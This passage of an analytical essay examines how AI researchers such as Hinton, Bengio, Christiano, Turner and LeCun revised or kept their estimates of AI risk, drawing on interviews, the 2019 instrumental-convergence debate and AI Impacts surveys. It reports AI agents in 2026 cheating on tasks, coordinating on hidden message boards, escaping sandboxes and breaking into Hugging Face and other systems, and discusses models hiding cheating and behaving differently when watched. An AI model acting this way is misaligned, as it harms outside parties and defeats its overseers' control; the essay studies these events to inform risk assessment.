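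An essay that Hofstadter published in July 2023, only weeks after the interview, is further evidence against a complete change. In it, he was still attacking GPT-4's fluency. This is consistent with his new forecast, which rests on the speed of progress, and with his comment to Kim that the chatbots still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people. It is harder to reconcile with his remarks about meaning and thought. If all his beliefs had changed together, he should also have given up his low opinion of machine prose.

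Of the seven beliefs, three clearly moved:

- Arrival time went from centuries to possibly a few years, though the old figure is a memory and the change was probably spread over decades.
- Digital superiority went from something he had never imagined to something he expected soon.
- Understanding went from criticism of GPT-3 to granting the chatbots a good deal of meaning, with reservations that he kept.

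It is harder to judge whether Hofstadter changed his mind about humans losing control of AI, because he gave no earlier opinion to compare. He thought it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity, but he was at least as troubled that people might become insignificant beside minds they could not understand. He said that handing over to such successors might be acceptable if it took hundreds of years, so he objected to the speed as much as to any loss of control. His only advice on policy was "Caution", and he then said that people might already have set the forest on fire. He gave no probability of catastrophe. His own work is barely relevant, since he did not build language models and his regrets were about his theories.

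Hofstadter's lower opinion of the human mind and of human beings, which is not on the list, is therefore what makes him the best candidate for wholesale change. This supports coherence theory, but only modestly, because it rests on a single conversation. He was also not a wholly independent witness, since he told Kim that he had seen an interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work and compared the importance of AI to that of the wheel.

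### Paul Christiano: the same odds, much sooner

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano worked at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, made ChatGPT possible. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026.

In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent and its Safety and Security Committee. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026) that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported the remark on 10 September as support for Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic and issued his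 own warning.

The word "now" refers to the timing. Christiano had worried about loss of control for a decade. In a 2016 essay, which a reader quoted in reply to the personal statement, he wrote that he was "extremely unhappy" with "a significant risk of trouble". In December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Filan interviewed him on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, and began by asking how AI might threaten humanity's existence.

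In 2023 Christiano published probabilities that can be compared with his 2026 figures. He put the chance that AI systems built by people would take over at 15 per cent, and added 7 per cent for a later takeover by AI that other AI had built. He would have put the first figure at about 50 per cent if nobody tried to prevent such a takeover. His 2026 figures come from the personal statement and from lectures in Toronto's Hinton Lectures programme that November, which *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents in full.

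| Christiano's estimate | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, if developers take the fastest and easiest route or make no effort to avoid it | About 50% | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Takeover or permanent loss of control, allowing for efforts to prevent it | 15%, with no deadline | 4% within one year, 15% within three |

The first row hardly changed, and the second now has a deadline. The piecemeal view predicts this for someone who already accepted the argument and then came to expect dangerous systems sooner. His estimate of the overall risk must also have risen a little, because the risk does not end after three years. He also argued that very rapid progress makes alignment harder, which is another reason to raise the estimate.

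The figures are rough. The wording of the conditions differs between the two years, and Christiano said in 2023 that his numbers were good to only half a significant figure, so he might say 50 per cent one day and 33 or 66 per cent the next. A reader of the table could not distinguish a real rise from a half to two thirds from this day-to-day variation.

Christiano's reasons for the new timing concern AI systems that do AI research. Once they can do all of it, each improvement in training yields more and better automated researchers, who then find further improvements. Diminishing returns and a shortage of computing power could stop this loop. He thought the evidence was very uncertain, but that the loop might be strong enough to overcome both. In that case, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the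 transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He thought full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years.

Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying that he was generally happy with his past predictions, but that his most obvious error was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". Christiano said he had made two large updates in the preceding two months. One came from how well AI systems performed on research tasks in mathematics and computer science. The other came from reports by Anthropic and METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which suggested that the pace of progress had roughly doubled within 6 to 12 months. Zvi comments that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano described was remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016.

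In the same interview Christiano gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slowed down. With a 50 per cent chance of disaster if it arrived, the risk for the year is roughly 17 per cent, which agrees with his remark that full speed would mean significantly more than 10 per cent. Most of the urgency comes from the timing, since someone who kept the 50 per cent figure but gave superintelligence a 3 per cent chance of arriving that year would put the risk at 1.5 per cent.

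Christiano also became more certain about control. In 2023 he said it was unclear how hard the problem was and whether models would learn to deceive the people training them, and he had little sympathy for anyone confident either way. By September 2026 he wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment. He noted that developers train agents to earn as much reward as they can, and that it had long seemed possible in theory that this would teach them to undermine human control and hide what they had done. The incidents of 2026 suggested to him that the theory was right. In the lectures he added that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly.

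Critics can accept that evidence and still doubt how far it reaches. Christiano argues that if a much more capable system carried out a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the break-in could grow until people were unable to undo it. Zvi thinks many people disagree with him on this point, and lists ways such an episode might end well. The system might stop once it had collected its reward, or hold back because it judged the risks too great, or people might notice in time. Nobody has yet built such systems, so people's estimates of how likely these endings are may depend heavily on what they already believed.

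Greater freedom to speak explains little of Christiano's change. When he left OpenAI in 2021, he signed its standard agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company, and he had not discussed the agreement publicly before a reader asked him about it in September 2026. He also published little while he worked for the government. But he had stated his concerns openly in 2016, 2021 and 2023, and he gave his strongest warning just as he joined OpenAI's board, although directors usually speak cautiously. One reader thought he had softened the warning's tone because of his new position, while another found it stark compared with his earlier writing.

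Christiano's attitude to the companies also changed in a way that simple coherence among his beliefs would not predict. Hinton left Google because he was alarmed, but Christiano became more alarmed and joined OpenAI. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism, and that the industry was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion.

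He wanted developers to slow down while they still could. In Zvi's account, he reasoned that if a company builds a dangerous system and then pauses, somebody may steal the weights and continue with less care, and the company will feel that it has to race the thief. Security therefore has to improve before the moment when stopping matters most. This view follows from his beliefs about timing and security and doesn't require a change of outlook.

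### Alex Turner's one in three

Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026. That October he told the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi that there was a one-in-three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years without being told to, according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. He added that the outcome depended on what people did next. Turner had earlier written essays questioning the standard arguments that AI systems will seek power, so his estimate looks like a greater reversal than Christiano's.

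The reasons NDTV reports are compatible with his old doubts. Engineers can check a bridge against established principles, he said, but nobody has built AI that way, and even its developers can't fully explain what it does. A system may behave differently when it detects that people are watching. Researchers don't know how to give a system priorities that it will reliably follow. He also told the audience that, according to a researcher at a leading laboratory, people there no longer checked AI-generated work themselves and had built a second AI system to monitor the first.

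None of this depends on the premise that a capable system will seek control as a means to almost any goal. A person can reject that premise and still fear a powerful system that learned the wrong priorities in training, under the supervision of another system with the same fault. If Turner kept his objections and reached his estimate this way, he changed his mind belief by belief. If he came to accept the arguments he had criticised without new evidence for them, that would be a sign that he changed his mind all at once. We can't tell which happened from the estimate alone, because he could have reached it by revising different factors.

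Turner's account of why he left Google is more revealing. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he traces his resignation to January 2026, when Department of Homeland Security officers killed at least two people. He objected to Google selling cloud services to the department, and his campaign inside the company grew into an attempt to stop it from signing a contract with the Pentagon. In a longer essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he blames powerful people and institutions for failing to keep their ethical promises about AI under pressure.

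In September, Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* reported that Turner said he had stepped down over concerns similar to Coxon's, which were about AI killing everyone. His July essays had a different emphasis. He may have had both reasons in June and mentioned the one that suited each occasion, or the report may have paraphrased him loosely. He may also have come to see his resignation differently once extinction was on his mind. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments and the research on remembered opinions make this last possibility worth taking seriously. The July essays deserve more weight because he wrote them sooner after resigning.

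The two reasons are connected logically as well as emotionally. Any estimate of AI risk includes a guess about how companies and governments will behave when caution would mean giving up money or power. Someone who watches his employer abandon a promise about weapons has evidence that its promises about safety are weak too. A dispute about a military contract could therefore reasonably raise Turner's estimate of the danger, although it had no bearing on how capable AI was or what goals it might acquire.

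His figure is high even among worried specialists. Novara Media also quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The two men knew much the same research, so the difference between them probably comes from judgment.

### Moves toward less concern

If beliefs change together when a person becomes alarmed, the same should happen when a person becomes calmer. Someone who grows more hopeful that AI can be controlled should then also see their own work as more useful, AI companies as more responsible and regulation as less urgent, even without new evidence on those points.

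Bengio is the best test of this among the researchers who raised the alarm in 2023. In 2026 he gained hope for a technical solution, which changed how he saw his own work and ranked the dangers, but not what he demanded of governments or thought of the companies.

The safety worker who wrote about the swarm of OpenAI agents also grew calmer for a time, before the attack on Hugging Face, but did not dismiss the risk. This is weak evidence for belief-by-belief change, because it relies on one person's memory and includes no number from 2022.

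AI progress had sped up by late 2026, so a researcher who had become less worried by then must have had a reason other than the pace of progress, such as new confidence in alignment methods or new doubt about the argument for catastrophe. Either would be a separate change of belief. If the researcher had also lengthened their forecasts without any evidence that progress was slowing, that would suggest a general change of outlook instead.

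## What set off the shifts, and why Yann LeCun did not move

Hinton and Bengio knew the main arguments for AI risk years before ChatGPT, but neither raised the alarm until an AI system surprised him. LeCun knew the same arguments and saw the same systems but stayed calm, so an explanation of why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds should also explain why he did not.

### Five kinds of trigger

The triggers in these cases fall into five kinds.

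| Case | Surprising capability | Theoretical argument | Another researcher's example | Personal or emotional event | Change of job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2023 | PaLM and ChatGPT | His own comparison of digital and analogue hardware | None named | None named | Left Google after his views had changed |
| Bengio, 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Safety research and Hinton's lecture, both after he had become worried | None; he says he and Hinton did not confer | Thoughts of his grandson | None at the time |
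| Hofstadter, by 2023 | Programs from Deep Blue to ChatGPT | None named | Saw an interview with Hinton | Depression, perhaps as an effect | None |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI's results on research tasks | AI research that speeds itself up | None named | None named | Joined OpenAI's board after his views had changed |
| Turner, 2026 | None named | Nobody can reliably set an AI system's priorities | A researcher's account of unchecked AI work | Killings by federal officers | Left Google DeepMind before giving his estimate |

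Every case but Turner's involved a surprising capability. Hinton's comparison of hardware is the only theoretical argument that clearly helped to start a change, and he had worked it out himself. Bengio read Russell's argument in 2019 without becoming alarmed, and he read more about AI safety once he was worried.

Most job changes came too late to have triggered the shifts. Turner is the exception. He resigned over a military contract and gave his one-in-three estimate four months later.

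Seeing other researchers speak out seems to have affected when people spoke more than what they believed. Hofstadter had been frightened for years before he saw Hinton's interview, and Turner linked his resignation to Coxon's concerns only after Coxon had made headlines. LeCun had worked under Hinton and alongside Bengio, so he would have been a likely convert if example alone could change a mind.

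Emotional triggers are hard to assess because few people admit to them, and a scientist might never notice that a mood had changed their view. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, did admit to one. In 2023 he wrote that language models would not destroy humanity, and three years later he argued that superintelligence would probably coexist with people in peace. A couple of months after that, he wrote that AI would inevitably disempower humanity. Readers asked what had changed his mind. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, on his blog Noahpinion, he explains that the simple answer was "I was in a worse mood", because his rabbit was sick. He also thought that things had become scarier since 2023. The rabbit's illness was not evidence about AI, so at least part of the change was in tone.

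### Why the arguments had not been enough

Bostrom's 2014 book and Russell's 2019 book both argue that if people build machines more intelligent than themselves, they may lose control of them. A researcher can accept this and stay calm as long as such machines seem a remote prospect.

An argument is also no longer new after the first reading. By 2022 Hinton and Bengio had taken account of the arguments they knew, or believed they had. ChatGPT's command of language could still change their estimates because it surprised them.

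The arguments were open to dispute as well. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that capable agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. A busy researcher could reasonably leave that dispute to specialists while such machines did not exist.

A chatbot's fluency settles none of this, but it did contradict Hinton's and Bengio's own forecasts. Bengio had argued in print that such systems lacked ingredients for reasoning, and Hinton had taken GPT-3's small size as a sign of how far the models had to go. These forecasts had made the danger seem distant. Both men had good reason to trust their own expertise over a philosopher's book, and now that expertise led them to conclude they had been wrong.

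Vivid examples may also have helped change researchers' minds, and they certainly affect people who have no forecast to correct. Coxon's September 2026 post warning about extinction repeated claims that others had made for years, but it spread much further. Fortune (2026) reports one theory, that the Hugging Face break-in had given people a tangible example of AI going rogue. A journalist whose column appears in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) had earlier heard the case for extinction from Nate Soares, who wrote a book on the subject with Yudkowsky. The conversation stuck with the journalist, who thought the topic premature at best and did not write about it until that summer's incidents prompted the column.

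### The debate of 2019

LeCun stated his position on control three years before ChatGPT. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an opinion article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They reasoned that animals evolved a survival instinct, which gave rise to the impulse to dominate others, and that AI has neither because it never had to evolve.

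Russell, Bengio and others then argued with LeCun on Facebook, and a reader preserved the thread in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. "Instrumental convergence" is the claim that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

Russell replied that a machine can behave dangerously without instinct, hatred or ambition. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is q. The robot can expect 1 − q if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever q is above zero.

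LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to build a very powerful machine with that objective and no safeguards. In the example, engineers would add a penalty c for harming the person. Pressing the button then yields 1 − c, so the robot presses it only if c is smaller than q, the chance of being switched off. If that chance is 1 per cent, a penalty of 0.05 is enough to stop it. LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people but which no manufacturer would build.

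Both men are right about the robot, but they disagree about what happens outside the example. Each possible harm needs its own penalty, and a harm nobody thought of has none. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such caveats to write down, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough. Russell added that developers already gave machines bad objectives. Facebook, where LeCun worked, had once ranked posts to maximise clicks, as LeCun had just mentioned in the thread. LeCun thought this supported his own case, since Facebook had noticed the bad effects and changed the objective. He expected mistakes with any new technology, and pointed out that early jetliners had lost wings.

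Much therefore depends on whether people can correct a mistake in time. LeCun thought they could, for several reasons:

- Engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, whereas parents and governments can only teach people or punish them.
- A superintelligent machine still has a body or a building, which people can attack.
- A second machine built only to stop a rogue one would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

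LeCun also thought that if an AI were clever enough to foil people's attempts to set its objectives, people could build an equally powerful AI to set them. He compared this second system to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one network, the generator, produces fake data and the discriminator is trained to detect it. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against an unchanging discriminator goes wrong by settling on one kind of output that gets past it. He also worried that as a system becomes more powerful, a flaw in its objective does more damage and people have less time to react.

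### What Bengio believed in 2019

The thread also supports Bengio's later recollection that in 2019 he had begun to doubt that humans could control AI, because he expressed that doubt there. He wrote that it was "not clear" whether people could handle badly specified objectives, though it seemed reasonable to think they would manage in the future. He suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk.

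He had also worried that even if somebody found a way to make AI safe, another person could release a dangerous system out of greed or foolishness, and in 2023 he voiced nearly the same worry about misuse of a safe recipe. Back then he agreed with LeCun that these concerns were quite different from the *Terminator* scenarios in the media, which supports his later explanation of why he had called such fears "ridiculous". He was also sure that superior machines would not arrive soon: "it is not for tomorrow such machines will exist."

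Three years before ChatGPT, Bengio was undecided about control, worried about reckless people, and confident that there was plenty of time. By 2023, only his confidence about time was plainly wrong in his own view. His change of mind that year therefore looks more piecemeal than his memoir alone suggests, although he did move from "not clear" on control in 2019 to the firmer conclusion that nobody yet knew how to control an AI agent.

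### LeCun since ChatGPT

LeCun's main claim about language models is that they lack a model of the world. They learn to predict text, whereas he wants a system that learns to predict what will happen next in its surroundings, including the effects of its own actions. He does not think larger language models will reach human-level intelligence without this ability. In 2023 he used the example of a teenager learning to drive to illustrate what he thought AI was missing.

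He had published a design for such a system in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. In outline, it would work like this:

1. The system observes its surroundings and forms a description of the current situation.
2. It imagines a sequence of actions, and its world model predicts the result of each.
3. It scores the predicted results against an objective. Engineers fix part of the objective, and the system learns the rest.
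4. It carries out the sequence with the best score.

Under this plan, safety depends on what goes into the objective in step 3. LeCun had already written in the Facebook thread that an autonomous system's objective would need a trainable part so that its handlers could teach it to behave. His belief about how people will build advanced AI supports his belief that they can control it.

LeCun's statements since then differ mainly in tone. In October 2025, *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* in The New York Times contrasted him with Bengio, who had said he lost sleep over the thought of an AI-designed pathogen. In the writer's paraphrase, LeCun thought discussions of existential risk were ridiculous, and he called AI an amplifier of human intelligence. A year later he had left Meta and was running his own company, AMI Labs. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns'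 about human extinction*, reports that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

| Belief | Before ChatGPT | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival time | No good design for an autonomous machine exists (2019) | No date; expects human-level AI to need another method | None visible |
| Digital superiority | Discusses superintelligent machines as something people might build (2019) | No dated statement | Unclear |
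| Understanding | Learning methods are far too inefficient for the real world (2019) | A teenager learns to drive in 20 hours (2023) | Little |
| Control belief | Much easier to control AI than people (2019) | Rogue-agent incidents are "totally preventable" (October 2026) | None |
| Own work | No dated statement | AI will bring a new era of prosperity (October 2025) | Unclear |
| Policy | Shape behaviour through laws and objectives that people can update (2019) | Rejects the premise of the pause letter (March 2023) | None visible |
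| Overall risk | No high risk of building an existential threat by accident (2019) | Not worried "at all" (October 2026) | None |

### Two reasons for calm

In 2019 LeCun and Bengio agreed that machines of this kind were far off but disagreed about whether people could control them. When ChatGPT led Bengio to stop believing they were far off, his doubt about control became a reason for alarm. If LeCun had changed his forecast too, he would still have had his arguments about safeguards. Growiec and Prettner's illustrative values for LeCun follow the same pattern.

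But LeCun also kept the forecast. He had two reasons not to worry, and either one could have been enough. So his case shows that ChatGPT was not alarming by itself, but we can't tell from it which belief kept him from worrying.

LeCun's low opinion of language models also supports his belief about control, though he held that belief on other grounds, because it gives him a reason to discount some of the evidence that moved Bengio. After GPT-4, Bengio expected human-level AI to share the known faults of existing neural networks. LeCun still expects a different kind of machine, so he can see evidence that language models cheat or deceive as evidence about a technology that won't lead to human-level intelligence.

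LeCun's view of the 2026 incidents is a better clue to why he stayed calm. OpenAI's agents had supposedly been working in sandboxes, closed environments cut off from the internet. Forlini quotes LeCun as saying that these were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI labs lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He did not say that the agents were too weak to matter, which would have been the natural reply if his calm rested only on a low opinion of language models.

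This explanation creates a problem for his 2019 argument, which assumed that people clever enough to build a powerful machine would not be foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. In 2026 he was saying that leading developers had done something much like that. He could answer that these systems were far from superintelligent, so the mistakes did little harm and the companies would learn from them, as aircraft makers learned from planes that lost their wings. He could also say that his own design would not have the same faults. Neither answer would reassure people who expect the same companies, under the same commercial pressure, to build something much more powerful soon.

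LeCun's opinion of his opponents seems to have hardened more than his opinion of AI. In 2019 he argued sharply but in detail with Russell, and listed points they might agree on, such as that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives. By 2026 he was saying that many people in AI safety had an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much effort into AI risk. He called it "super toxic" and said that Dario Amodei was "deluded". A coherence theorist would expect this, since it is easier to reject an argument if you think the people making it are unreliable. Years of disputes with them may also have given him separate reasons for his harsher view.

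Bengio explains the split more charitably, comparing it to a familiar effect in machine learning, in which several models fit the same data equally well but disagree strongly about cases the data don't cover. Nobody has data on machines more intelligent than people, so researchers who agree about every existing system can disagree about the next one without either side ignoring any facts.

### Witnesses who share a source

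Two Turing Award winners changed their minds within a few months. How much the second change of mind adds to the evidence that the danger is real depends on whether it was independent of the first.

Bengio said that he and Hinton had reached their conclusions without talking to each other. That does not make their conclusions statistically independent, because both men were reacting to the same family of language models. If fluent text makes a machine look more intelligent than it is, as LeCun believes, it could have misled both of them in the same way.

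An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader gives a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. Suppose also that an expert who studies the question becomes alarmed with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. One alarmed expert is then 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 times as likely if the claim is true, so the reader's odds become 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent.

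If a second expert is independent of the first, the ratio is 3 × 3 = 9 and the odds become 9 to 4. If instead the two share a source, suppose that the second expert simply has the same reaction as the first in four cases out of five and makes a fresh judgment in the fifth. The probability that both are alarmed is then

- 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.552 if the claim is true, and
- 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.168 if it is false.

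The ratio of these is about 3.3, hardly more than for one expert alone.

| Illustrative evidence | Ratio | Chance that the danger is serious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% |
| One alarmed expert | 3 | 43% |
| Two alarmed experts, independent | 9 | 69% |
| Two alarmed experts who share a source | 3.3 | 45% |
| Two alarmed experts and one calm one, all independent | 4.5 | 53% |

The second witness raises the probability by 26 percentage points if independent of the first, and by about 2 if not. The last row adds a calm expert, such as LeCun, who would stay calm with probability 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. This halves the ratio. People who cite the two alarmed prize-winners but leave out LeCun, who shared the prize with them, are counting selectively.

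The overlap between Hinton and Bengio varies by belief and is greatest for digital superiority, where Bengio credits Hinton's Cambridge lecture with explaining the point. Bengio's agreement is still some evidence for it, because he is well placed to find a flaw in an argument about training networks and did not find one. The overlap is smaller for arrival time. Hinton had been struggling to make analogue hardware work, and Bengio had been developing a new training method that he thought might improve reasoning, so each had evidence that the other lacked. On control, Hinton gave his own reason to a reporter in 2015, while Bengio was responding largely to Russell. LeCun stayed calm despite the evidence they all shared, so 80 per cent may overstate how closely the experts' reactions followed one another.

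Hofstadter's alarm adds less independent evidence than his reputation suggests, because he had seen the same chatbots and an interview with Hinton before he spoke to Kim. Someone alarmed by different evidence would be a more independent witness, and such evidence was available in 2026.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face reported a break-in by AI agents. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company replaced stolen credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

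The details came out in late August, after METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, examined limited OpenAI records for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents (running copies of AI models) that were not supposed to communicate had posted more than 70,000 messages on a hidden message board. Some had been working on impossible tasks and used the board to look for ways to cheat, such as finding the answers on another company's server. About 700 took part in the attack, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*.

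Other disclosures followed. Agents had attacked OpenAI's own internal networks more than once, and Anthropic and Meta said their models had also reached outside systems during tests. Researchers then found about 18,000 messages between OpenAI agents on an obscure German wiki, dating back to May. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had hit RubyGems, a widely used store of software code, but called their actions "benign".

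Researchers who were already worried took the incidents as confirmation. Bengio called the break-in a "wake-up call", but added that controlled tests had shown such cheating and deception for months. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, called it clear evidence that nobody knows how to build these systems safely. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Christiano said the incidents supported a theory he had long taken seriously.

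Hinton's estimate of the risk may have risen. In September he told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In December 2024 he had said 10 to 20 per cent within 30 years, which is lower, about 3.5 to 7 per cent per decade, if the risk is spread evenly. But Hinton never thought it was spread evenly, and calling an estimate "not unreasonable" is weaker than making it. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

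No prominent AI researcher who had dismissed the danger before July seems to have changed sides in public because of the incidents, though some may have done so privately. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in Sweden, replied to Bengio that it was a category error to call an agent reckless instead of the company that built it and failed to contain it. She and LeCun agree on who was at fault, but she concludes that companies should face much stronger legal duties, with testing requirements, incident reporting and liability for foreseeable harm.

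The incident bears on the 2019 debate. OpenAI set the tasks, but nobody asked the agents to break into another company. They did so as a means to an end, as in Russell's example of the coffee robot. LeCun can reply that the missing safeguard was also the one he had described. Both men would have expected something like this from developers who took too little care, so the break-in hardly favours either. The agents' messages fit Russell's example imperfectly, because a robot that protects itself to finish its task would not agree to sacrifice both. CBS News reports that some agents pressed others to accept "permadeath" for the good of the "collective", even at the cost of their own tasks.

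Most of the people who did change their minds were not famous researchers. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who had found the arguments convincing since 2022 but felt their force only after the break-in. Flourish's *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026) is by a blogger who thought in June that most views on AI had some merit, and whose view of what would happen and when changed over the summer. The first reason given is that AIs are "already out of control".

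Both of these writers changed their minds about control and timing together, whereas Bengio's forecast changed in 2023 before his conclusion about control did. Changing both together was sensible, because the break-in is direct evidence that present safeguards fail and the agents' skill is evidence of fast progress. The journalist in *The Star* thinks models could not have done this six months earlier. Christiano kept the two questions separate, shortening his forecast for other reasons and using the incidents as evidence about control.

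It is less clear how much we can learn about superior systems from a break-in by current ones. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, concluded earlier in 2026 that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that could cause a loss of control. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) cited that finding in September, alongside Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year.

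LeCun says the incidents were preventable, which developers can test by building better sandboxes. He will have been right about the cause if the break-outs then stop, but if agents keep escaping from well-designed sandboxes, he will need another explanation and his confidence about control will be harder to defend.

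## What surveys of the wider field show

The press picks out researchers who change their minds dramatically, so the cases of Hinton and Bengio can't show how common such changes were. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed hundreds of AI researchers in summer 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and larger numbers in October 2023 and December 2024.

### The AI Impacts surveys

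Katja Grace has led these surveys since the first round in 2016. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) surveyed recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences, between June and August 2022. For the next round, the group wrote to about 20,000 authors from five conferences and a journal, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 respondents. The results of the December 2024 round did not appear until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, the group sent 19,874 invitations to authors from the same six outlets, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

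For arrival time, respondents estimated when the chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would reach 50 per cent. For overall risk, they gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The group kept nearly all its questions the same in every round so that it could compare answers between rounds.

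| | Summer 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines could do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Median risk of extinction or similar | About 5% | 5% | 10% |

Other accounts of the 2022 data give 2060 for high-level machine intelligence. The mean risk in the last round was 18.3 per cent, well above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles as 1, 10 and 25 per cent, so even in the middle half of the field, some researchers put the risk 25 times higher than others.

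In 2023, 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and in 2024, 10 per cent did. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95 per cent of those who answered one question reached the end. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median risk of 5 per cent, so people with a long-standing worry about AI did not produce that figure.

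This defence is stronger for the results of a single round than for the change between rounds. The response rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024 while the median risk estimate rose, so the 2024 respondents may have been a more interested group. The surveys probably also underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in these outlets.

### Earlier dates and a steady risk

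ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the extinction statement all appeared between AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers in summer 2022 and October 2023. The median forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 12 years closer from one survey to the next, but researchers' answers about extinction were similar overall.

That may look odd, since overall risk depends partly on arrival time. But the main question about extinction had no deadline, and another version asked about the next 100 years. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level machines are equally likely to arrive in any year, given that they have not arrived already. If the median wait is m years, the chance that they arrive within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m). The surveys' median dates then give these chances:

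| Survey | Median wait | Arrival within 20 years | Arrival within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 37 years | 31% | 85% |
| 2023 | 24 years | 44% | 94% |
| 2024 | 18 years | 54% | 98% |

A respondent who thinks disaster has a fixed chance of following advanced AI would not change their answer to the question without a deadline. Their answer for the next 100 years would rise from 5 per cent to 5.6 in 2023 and 5.8 in 2024. Only their answer for the next 20 years would rise steeply. The piecemeal view therefore predicts the steady median of 2023.

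It also means that the question could miss a change like Hinton's. His forecast moved by decades while his pessimism about control stayed much the same, and someone who changed in this way could become far more frightened without giving a different answer.

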